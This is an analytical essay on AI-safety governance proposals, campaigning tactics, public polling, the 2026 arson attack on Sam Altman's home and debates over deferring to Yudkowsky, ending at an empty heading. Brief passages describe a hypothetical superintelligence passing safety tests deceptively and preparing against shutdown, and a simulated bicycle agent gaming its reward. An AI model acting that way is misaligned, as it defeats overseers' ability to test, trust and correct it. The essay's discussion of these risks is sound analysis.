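Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who gave MIRI cryptocurrency in 2021, proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in a November 2023 essay. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anyone in charge. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. He argues that with good defences in place, people would need less central control, because a single attacker could do less damage.

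This approach is attractive because most of it would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But air filters and secure software might not help against an AI far more capable than the people using them. Buterin doesn't rely on them entirely. In January 2025 he supported making people legally liable for harm from AI, and suggested that, if this proved too weak, governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

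People can also spread the benefits of AI without publishing model weights. Forethought's comparison of a single AI project with several relies on companies competing to sell access. A hospital in Kenya could then use a powerful model without being able to remove its safeguards. But the companies would still have control and could cut off the hospital's access.

### Yudkowsky's earlier plan

Yudkowsky used to have a very different answer, which was that a small, careful team should build the first safe superhuman AI. By the mid-2010s, the plan was for the team to first use a limited AI to carry out a *pivotal act*, and for people to decide later what a more powerful AI should do with the future.

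A pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's sense, is an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, by settling the outcome in humanity's favour or greatly improving its odds. He made the definition strict so that researchers couldn't apply it to anything vaguely useful. One example is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. If a rival were a year behind, each researcher would have the equivalent of 10,000 years to work on alignment. A cruder example, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic, is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the chips in every large AI data centre. It illustrates his view that a pivotal act had to stop everyone else from building an AI that kills people.

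Yudkowsky described the second stage first, in 2004. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were and had grown up further together. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his *volition* is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolating* someone's volition means working out such choices for much harder questions. The result is *coherent* to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree.

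Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. The AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no.

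Yudkowsky included everybody because he thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and because he didn't want to give people a reason to fight over the AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the reference website where he later explained his ideas, gives each living person equal weight. A commenter there doubted that this would prevent a fight, since equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needed.

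Combining the wishes is also difficult. Under one proposal, people's extrapolated selves would bargain, and if they failed to agree, a person chosen at random would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that if 1 per cent of people wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the random choice would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to everyone else. That is slightly worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything in return for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the page in 2023, and wrote that extrapolated volition "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways".

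### Did humanity consent?

In 2026 Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Shapira that Yudkowsky had wanted his team at MIRI to build an AI and carry out a pivotal act, which she called a coup. She objected that nobody had consulted humanity, and that Yudkowsky had never asked whether it was acceptable for him to try to "usurp the entire world". Shapira replied that the idea of extrapolated volition already included enough consent, and that Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer to carrying out the plan. Elmore saw no evidence of that and asked when he would have started.

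Elmore is right that MIRI initially hoped to build a safe AI itself, and as late as 2013 its mission statement allowed for doing so "as necessary". Her account fits the later period less well. In 2017 MIRI described a path to safety that involved an AI with just enough ability to end the immediate danger, and some readers took this to be MIRI's own plan. MIRI replied in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that it was describing what it would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that it was "not trying to develop AGI" but to help those who would. A small group would still be acting for everyone on this path, though that group might not have been MIRI.

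Shapira's reply answers only part of the objection, because what people would agree to if they knew more is different from what they have agreed to. A surgeon who is sure that a patient would accept an operation if she understood it still has to ask her. Yudkowsky recognised this in 2004. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition despite his protests. But he thought an AI needed different precautions, because it could predict Fred far better than any politician.

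He did include a way for people to refuse. If their extrapolated selves didn't want to be governed this way, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down. But the AI would decide whether they had refused, and only after somebody had switched it on. The version on Arbital moves further from equal consent. It gives the project's contributors a veto based on their extrapolated wishes, with the largest contributors counting most, to guard against a majority whose deepest wishes turned out to be monstrous.

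It is even harder to argue that people consented to the pivotal act, because it happens before anyone's wishes are extrapolated. Soares doesn't claim that they did. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, he agrees that a healthy worldwide collaboration would be better, but argues that none exists, so preventing the catastrophe falls to whoever can do it. That could justify emergency action, just as a passer-by may break down the door of a burning house. But the passer-by can see the fire, while much of the world doesn't accept that AI poses an emergency.

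*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course together, instead of relying on a single act. Critch accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more practical and require less extreme risks. A small team that melted the world's chips, for example, would also need a way to deal with the police.

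### Nobody, until it is safe

MIRI now holds that no one, including MIRI, should build superintelligence. If MIRI is right about alignment, someone could legally own a superintelligence, but no one could control it. Voting rules and trusts can't fix that, so MIRI wants governments to stop every project to build one, including their own.

This is a large change from 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. That was his reason for thinking somebody must carry out a pivotal act. The draft treaty is meant to make that decision possible by tracking chips and restricting research. MIRI hasn't shown that this would work, and Yudkowsky's old objection is still one of the best arguments against it. But MIRI no longer expects anyone to align an AI well enough for a pivotal act, so it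 considers a treaty the less hopeless option.

People can reach the same position without sharing MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Elmore's argument about consent would apply even to a superintelligence that worked perfectly, because the public would still not have agreed to it. Neither argument implies that no one could ever own advanced AI, and both Elmore and MIRI's treaty drafters leave open what should happen after a stop.

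### If one company finishes a year early

Suppose an American company completes a superintelligence that passes every safety test it has, and its closest rival needs another year.

*Under company governance*, the managers decide what to do with the AI, and a trust or foundation can replace the directors who supervise them. But the directors depend on the managers for information, and the competition that was supposed to restrain the company is gone for a year. The employees who brought Altman back in 2023 would also have less influence, because the company could now do without them.

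*Under a national project*, the president would take control of the AI system and its weights would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner would want the government to spend part of the year on further safety work. China would have that same year to steal or sabotage the system. The president would also have sole use of an AI that could replace the officials and soldiers who might disobey him.

Under Forethought's international project, the company should not have been able to do this alone. If it trained the system without permission, it broke the members' ban. If it was the project's contractor, the project owns the model, and deploying it would need two-thirds of the votes because it is a major decision. In the meantime, each of the nine founders would have access to the kill switches.

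*Under wide distribution*, the company could end its monopoly in an afternoon by publishing the weights, but that would also give a superintelligence to every hostile state and terrorist group. Someone who follows Buterin would more likely want the company to spend the year fixing the world's software and preparing vaccines, and to share access gradually, although this would leave one company in charge during that year.

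*If nobody may own the system*, the company has to switch it off and hand over or destroy the weights. The system's test results wouldn't change MIRI's mind, because a superintelligence with goals of its own would know how to pass. Under Yudkowsky's earlier plan, a team that really understood its AI would have used the year to stop everyone else. MIRI doesn't think any company has that understanding. Switching the system off may also fail if the AI has already had time to prepare for it.

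## Insiders, protesters and the dispute over tactics

Only people with power can adopt licensing laws, treaties and international AI projects, and members of the movement disagree about how to get them to do so. An *inside strategy* is to seek change through access to officials and companies, for example by advising a senator or taking a safety job at a frontier developer. An *outside strategy* is to seek it through public pressure, such as protests, petitions and letters from voters.

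Fear of extinction only partly explains who protests and who works with insiders. MIRI expects extinction and now campaigns in public, while Scott Alexander, whose p(doom) is below 25 per cent, calls himself a boring moderate on good terms with AI companies. But MIRI also turned to campaigning partly because it found the public easier to talk to than expected, and many protesters aren't especially worried about extinction. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

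Many campaigners use both strategies. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco the next month.

One commenter on *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* argues that p(doom) is only one of many things that should affect how much government action a person wants. The same applies to tactics, which should be judged by how much they would change the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 80 per cent and expects protests to cause a backlash that raises it to 82. Another puts it at 10 per cent and expects protests to win laws that cut it to 8. Only the second person should protest, even though the first is more worried.

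### The argument over a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could ruin both. Demands that draw a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also fears that campaigners who take up everybody's complaints about AI will end up dropping existential risk. But he concedes that working inside leaves a huge gap in understanding between a small group and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

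Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls Leicht's view "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The industry has far more money than the movement. Leading the Future, a pro-AI network of political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks the movement can compete only by allying with people who have power of their own, such as voters and workers. He thinks job losses and surveillance stem from the same problem that worries people who fear extinction, which is that nobody holds a group of billionaires to account.

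That diagnosis would bring in many allies, but MIRI doesn't share it. MIRI thinks a superintelligence built by an accountable public body would kill people just as surely. Someone who joined the movement to rein in billionaires might be satisfied once the government owned the AI, and would then leave the coalition when MIRI most needed them. Leicht's fear about dropping existential risk is therefore reasonable.

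The movement's record in the states partly supports each man's view. California's SB 53 became law without a mass movement behind it, which suggests the inside strategy can get laws passed. But the law was weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed, and late amendments weakened it further. A large number of angry voters might have made those concessions riskier for politicians.

John Sherman's brief job at the Center for AI Safety illustrates the danger to credibility. Sherman, a former television producer, wants to raise the subject of existential risk through "side roads" such as parents' worries about their children. The Center hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. He said he regretted the language and had meant that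 the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. He didn't talk like a researcher, which made him both useful and risky to employ.

PauseAI makes its own case for a popular movement in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Da Rui and Fournes argue there that such a movement could reduce catastrophic risk by making efforts to govern AI more likely to succeed, and that this approach is badly neglected.

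Some readers objected that more skilful politicians or companies could take over a successful movement. They cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to protect the public from railway companies. The railways may have ended up using it to suppress competition. AI companies could likewise create a sham regulator, have it ban everyone else's research and exempt their own work as "safety research".

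PauseAI's organisers answer that they can guard against this with a precise demand that is hard to twist, a balance of power between leaders and local chapters, and members who know what to watch for. They have one small example, in which a volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI and another, who had worked on climate change, warned within minutes that companies could use such guidelines the way polluters use greenwashing. That is encouraging, but a small group of committed organisers is much easier to keep on course than a movement of millions.

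### What the public wants and fears

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the most revealing questions made people choose between two policies:

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
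| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The "ban" would have stopped AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it was effectively a pause. People who preferred standards to a pause outnumbered those who preferred a pause by about three to one, but a clear majority preferred a pause to doing nothing. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That sounds much more like the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence than like California's SB 53.

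These answers are less contradictory than they look. The proposed standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, so respondents could reasonably have thought the standards would achieve the ban's purpose. People also tend to agree with a reassuring statement when no drawbacks or alternatives are mentioned. Supporters of a pause and supporters of regulation can both cite the survey, but the forced choices are better evidence because they make people choose between policies. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, and the stated margin of error is 4.2 points.

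The survey is weaker evidence of how much voters care. Fifty-six per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 18 per cent were more excited, but concern doesn't always lead to action. When a PauseAI volunteer in Australia first met a politician's staffer, the staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this implausible, because polls showed widespread concern, but later concluded that worried people mostly don't write to politicians. Since so few do, each letter may have a large effect. Another volunteer, in Tasmania, sent a single letter and was offered a meeting.

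According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This result could support both Leicht, who fears that a mass movement will have to campaign mainly on issues other than extinction, and McCoy, who says that campaigners worried about extinction will need allies to get it onto the agenda at all.

People who work on AI's present harms have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe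 but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

This is good news for a coalition, since the two kinds of warning don't seem to compete for the public's attention. But an experiment with headlines can't test Leicht's worry, which is about what negotiators drop from a bill when time and political favours run short.

### Blunt and moderate messages

When Alexander was advising on grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer groups with more prestigious staff. MIRI cited its moral clarity. He says most people in AI safety, including himself, are uncertain and look for the least bad incremental measures, such as keeping companies honest and studying how AIs form goals. MIRI thinks such measures are far too weak for the danger.

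Both sides say what they believe, and each also thinks its message is better public relations. The incrementalists think caution keeps academics, companies and officials willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks people are sick of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if somebody put the case plainly. Alexander calls the resulting book a crazy shot in the dark but doesn't dismiss it, because he had once doubted that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction was a good use of time, and it went on to bring many gifted students into the field. That success is weak evidence about the book, because a story that recruited science students at elite universities needn't have much in common with a message that would move ordinary voters.

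*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* points out that MIRI has to tell the public that alignment is very unlikely to work, while more hopeful researchers say it can be done. The two groups then partly cancel each other out and give everyone else an excuse to ignore both. The post tentatively suggests that they could agree to work hard on alignment and slow AI development as much as possible. This would suit people who already favour pacing better than it would suit MIRI, which would have to stop saying what it thinks is most important.

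The two messages may do less damage if they reach different people, since a senator's technical adviser will probably notice an exaggerated claim and a voter who has never heard of alignment may pay no attention to a carefully qualified one. But nobody can keep the audiences apart for long, because advisers read newspapers and companies quote campaigners' most extreme remarks to legislators.

### The radical flank effect

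Some campaigners think radicals help moderates even when few people agree with the radicals. In its fundraising appeal, PauseAI US says it doesn't need to win a treaty to do good. It expects most of its benefit to come from shifting the range of ideas that people consider respectable, so that more moderate safety measures become possible. The influence of a movement's radicals on support for its moderates is called the *radical flank effect*. It can be positive, if radicals make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

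Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, but the aims and tactics of a second group in the same movement were more radical in some versions than in others. When the second group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

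A real campaign gave a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), they report that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, and to support it more. The study had no comparison group that never heard of the protests, so it is harder to be sure that the protests caused the change.

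The radical groups themselves seem to lose support. In six earlier experiments, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements using them. So the same road blockade could help a moderate organisation and hurt the radical group, and it isn't clear which effect would matter more to whether a law passes.

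These studies give PauseAI US and MIRI less support than they might hope for. Both have radical aims but use lawful tactics, and in the experiments radical aims did not help moderate groups. Stop AI, a smaller group whose members have broken the law at OpenAI's offices, is closer to what the experiments tested, but its critics' attention also goes to groups that reject its methods.

The results may not carry over to AI for other reasons too. Most people already know about climate change and could probably name a respectable environmental charity. Few could name a moderate AI safety group, and moderates can't benefit from a contrast that nobody notices. The studies also measured people's attitudes, not what legislators did. No experiment of this kind has directly compared moderate and radical tactics among AI safety groups, so the idea that calls for a halt make it easier to pass laws requiring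 audits remains a guess. It is a reasonable one, partly because a politician who refuses a treaty can offer something smaller. The congressional staff who told Shapira they wouldn't do a treaty later asked about funding a safety institute, but Coxon's warning came in between, so the change may owe more to a former insider than to protesters.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outside gate on fire but hurt no one. Less than an hour later, authorities say, the attacker went to OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

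AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that, according to court filings, the defendant's writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". Prosecutors also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. The acting federal prosecutor promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026).

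In May, Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. His public defender says he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI, and that a mental health crisis caused his actions. In July she told reporters he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

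He had slight links to campaign groups. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that he had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act", but PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after he was told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

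Stop AI had already faced a more serious case in November 2025, when it announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that the group warned the authorities and AI companies.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, blames the message that extinction is imminent. She argues that when Yudkowsky and others keep repeating it, nobody should be surprised if an anxious young person turns to violence, even though Yudkowsky and the others never call for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing groups that want a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame the attack on the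 groups' existence, and that ignoring their concerns could push people at the margins further toward extremism.

The investor Steven Balik, speaking on Shapira's show, more bluntly accused Yudkowsky of calling for bombing in his *Time* article, but also said he was mostly "full of hot air". Shapira replied that the article was about enforcing a treaty. Balik also complained that AI companies' grandiose, almost religious talk had left people confused and frightened, and urged the companies to explain in practical terms what AI was good for.

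Weiss-Blatt's account of what could have happened in Moreno-Gama's mind is plausible. If the writings are his, he was repeating the movement's ideas. A campaigner who says that a few named executives are about to kill everyone should expect some listeners to wonder why they should obey the law. But a warning can inspire a crime without being wrong or irresponsible. People who took anti-abortion arguments literally have murdered doctors who performed abortions, and most people don't conclude that it is unacceptable to argue against abortion. It is also hard to infer much from one defendant whose state of mind is in dispute.

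Speakers can make such attacks less likely by explaining why violence would fail even if they are right about extinction. Injuring one chief executive would leave his company and all its competitors operating, and would make governments less willing to listen to the people asking for a treaty. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that peaceful organising also gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Transformer adds that decades of dire warnings about climate change haven't led to the violence against oil executives that critics of such warnings might expect. The comparison is plausible, though climate campaigners rarely say that an identifiable handful of people could kill everyone within a few years.

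Many of the people who celebrated the attack online seemed to be outside the movement. They wrote about it much as others had written about the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024, which suggests that hostility to rich executives can produce sympathy for violence without any beliefs about superintelligence. If the movement takes McCoy's advice and campaigns against unaccountable billionaires, it will also have to deal with that hostility.

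### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. Elmore's PauseAI US has always been a separate organisation, but the shared name led many people to treat the two as one. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership.

PauseAI's stated reason was that it criticises actions and does not attack people's character. It said such attacks conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence, and that the movement wouldn't win by vilifying people it was trying to bring into talks. It also said AI safety researchers were beginning to change their minds about a pause, and that campaigners should make this easy for them. PauseAI couldn't treat Elmore's social media posts as private opinions, because she had said they represented the worldview of PauseAI US.

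Elmore was less radical than some others in the movement about breaking the law. She told Goldman that she had expelled the two men who later founded Stop AI because they wanted to break it. Her dispute with PauseAI was about speech. She thinks it is wrong to work for or defend AI companies, and wrote that "there is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique". According to one critic's summary, she argues that the situation is an emergency, that people too easily ignore polite criticism, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that naming people brings in donations and volunteers.

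Most of that is plausible, but it doesn't show that the method works. Donations and volunteers prove that it appeals to people who already agree, but a pause needs support from people who don't. The critic added that harsh moral condemnation doesn't seem to have been very effective for animal rights, Elmore's previous cause. Shapira shares some of Elmore's judgments and thinks she makes others without enough argument, but replied that Elmore makes it easier for everyone to speak more frankly by going further than anyone else.

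Yudkowsky supported PauseAI's separation from PauseAI US and wrote that PauseAI had legitimate reasons for it. He said that in its position he would be "frantic to sever ties with PauseAI US" and would probably change his organisation's name to do so. When a reader asked whether he also accepted PauseAI's ban on attacking people's character, he answered that he wasn't endorsing its reasoning paragraph by paragraph.

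The reader had good reason to ask, because people have to judge character when they decide whom to trust with dangerous technology, and calling an insult a breach of nonviolence stretches the word a long way. A sensible compromise proposed in the same discussion was that organisations should stick to facts they can check, such as a company's broken promise, and let individuals say what those facts imply about somebody's motives. Other critics of Elmore objected only that some of her accusations were false or unfair. One man who works on AI safety complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery. A rule requiring accuracy would prohibit false accusations while still allowing true ones.

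Elmore has also argued for trials of AI developers modelled on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Her defenders say a trial is the lawful alternative to violence, and that recklessly endangering everyone may already be a crime. Her critics answer that the Nuremberg court applied laws made after the event and hanged some of the people it convicted. They add that safety researchers at AI companies, who could publish evidence for PauseAI to show politicians, are less likely to help people who say they will put them on trial if they win. Even someone who thinks these researchers deserve a trial might prefer getting their evidence to threatening them with one.

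### What funders allow

Some of PauseAI's critics suspect that money influenced the break. One wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund had ruled out all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, even jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The critic guessed that losing the money had made PauseAI too anxious about offending donors and their allies. Another reader doubted this because PauseAI's behaviour looked more conciliatory than anxious.

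The claim about the fund's rules is unconfirmed, and the claim about PauseAI's motives is a guess. PauseAI also had an ordinary reason to separate from the other organisation, which most people assumed was part of PauseAI but whose conduct it couldn't control. Some donors do pay for campaigning. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. That creates a different kind of dependence, because a group with one dominant donor has to worry about what that donor thinks.

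If a major funder did refuse to fund any advocacy, it would favour the inside strategy whatever its reasons, because researchers and policy advisers could still apply. A rule against funding groups that call for violence is easy to defend, especially after the attack on Altman's house. But a rule that also covered jokes would mostly penalise groups with many volunteers, because some volunteers are bound to joke about violence.

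Small sums matter to these groups. The British branch reported in *one year of pauseai uk* that the international organisation could fund it only until the end of June 2026 and that it had no money after that. A reader asked whether this meant raising £25,000 within a month. Leading the Future's reported $75 million is about two thousand times that amount.

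## Whether the most prominent voices should guide policy

A legislator who hears from campaigners, researchers and company lobbyists can't master alignment research to find out who is right. She has to rely partly on *deference*, which means adopting a view because of who holds it, without judging the reasons oneself. Much of the argument about Yudkowsky concerns how far others should defer to him.

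People who debate whether prominent voices should guide policy often confuse four roles: raising an alarm, advising on technical facts, designing policy and speaking for a movement. Someone who is often wrong can still usefully raise an alarm if the danger is great and checking takes little effort, because an alarm only has to be worth checking. A technical adviser has to get the details right and know how certain to be about them. Someone designing policy has to know how courts, companies and foreign governments will respond. Someone speaking for a movement needs its members' agreement.

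In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and the much more famous Albert Einstein signed it. The warning deserved investigation whether or not Szilard was the right person to run a weapons programme or negotiate with Stalin.

### The case for listening to Yudkowsky and MIRI

The case for giving Yudkowsky and MIRI extra weight has four premises:

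1. They saw the danger early.
2. Seeing it early shows good judgement.
3. They have thought about it longer than almost anyone else.
4. They don't profit from AI.

Yudkowsky and MIRI were early, though they had predecessors besides I. J. Good. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Researchers had also already seen AIs exploit loopholes in their instructions, which admirers sometimes credit MIRI with predicting. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Yudkowsky's contribution was to work out what might follow if such a program were cleverer than its makers, at a time when very few people took that question seriously.

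It is less clear whether being early is evidence of good judgement. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). In later reflections on the post, he compares Yudkowsky to the first person who took seriously the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, who wasn't necessarily the best judge of whether it was true. People can be early because they are overconfident and believe something before the evidence justifies it. Garfinkel would still defer slightly more to pioneers, all else being equal.

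The value of long experience depends on whether it came with feedback. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, together concluded that people should trust it only in fields that are regular enough to learn and where experts can find out when they are wrong. A chess player gets this feedback after every game, but nobody has had any about superintelligence. Twenty years of thinking about it have made Yudkowsky very familiar with the arguments, but experience without feedback doesn't make his probability estimates, or anyone else's, reliable.

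MIRI doesn't stand to profit in the ordinary sense, since it sells no AI and a halt wouldn't make its staff rich. But Garfinkel worries that a pioneer will be attached to his theory, and MIRI depends on donors who share its fears, so it would struggle to raise money if it announced that the danger was modest. This conflict of interest is real but far smaller than that of someone who owns part of an AI company.

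### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has studied the subject for a long time. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference. But he had noticed that Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post frightened many readers without offering substantial new arguments, which suggested that they were deferring to him anyway.

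The 1999, 2001 and 2008 forecasts in this table are on Garfinkel's list. The 2021 forecast comes from a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

| Year | What Yudkowsky expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010, leading to human extinction by default | Wrong |
| 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
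| 2008 | A small team with little computing power has a few insights, and its AI suddenly takes off | Looks wrong about computing power, otherwise unresolved |
| 2021 | At least a 16% chance that an AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | It happened |
| 2022 | AI almost certainly kills everyone | Unresolved |

The failed forecast about nanotechnology is the most damaging, because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI. According to Garfinkel, it was also a substantial part of the reason for founding MIRI, which hoped to build a superintelligence in time to manage the danger. Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that twenty isn't that young. He adds that Yudkowsky's published account of his early mistakes discusses his failure to see how hard alignment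 is, but not his habit of making dramatic, overconfident forecasts.

The 2008 forecast comes from a long debate with Robin Hanson, who thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and data. Hanson was closer to the truth about that, but he also praised Cyc, a project to hand-code common sense into a computer, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel is slightly unfair to Yudkowsky when he writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the original exchange, which Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky said that this "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end of the process.

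The Olympiad forecast is more useful because Christiano answered the same question. He put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A common way to score forecasts is by the logarithm of the probability each person gave to what happened. On that measure Yudkowsky beat Christiano by log₂(16/8), or one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have beaten him by log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. This result favours Yudkowsky, but it is only one question, and he too thought gold was unlikely.

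Garfinkel calls his own list cherry-picked. In his later reflections, he says that he used the examples that came to mind, and that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it. He stands by his claim that Yudkowsky is biased towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The list is strong enough evidence of this bias to justify discounting Yudkowsky's dates and probabilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether his arguments are sound.

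### Ideas and probabilities

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that breaking new ground comes with a mixed record, and that cautious people often have a clean record only because they never claimed anything big. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. He sees deference mainly as a way to find out which ideas deserve attention.

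Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that exact probabilities matter to people who must act now, such as a funder considering work to prevent a pandemic that could cause human extinction. If AI has a 99.99 per cent chance of killing everyone first, that work matters in only one possible future in 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in one in two, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky held the 99.99 per cent figure, and later became less sure that he did, but the calculation shows that a funder who copies someone else's confidence could greatly misjudge the value of other work.

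Ngo proposed dividing one's resources among worldviews and spending each share on what is most important according to that worldview. He would have given Yudkowsky's worldview 15 or 20 per cent. Shah pointed out that the size of the share still matters, since cutting it from 50 to 30 per cent moves a fifth of the resources.

Dividing resources among competing views works better for a foundation than for a legislature. A foundation with $100 million can spend $15 million as Yudkowsky would like, but Congress can't partly enact a worldwide halt to AI development. It could pay for research on verifying where AI chips are and what they are being used for, which would cost little and be invaluable if Yudkowsky turned out to be right.

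### Can anything prove Yudkowsky and Soares wrong?

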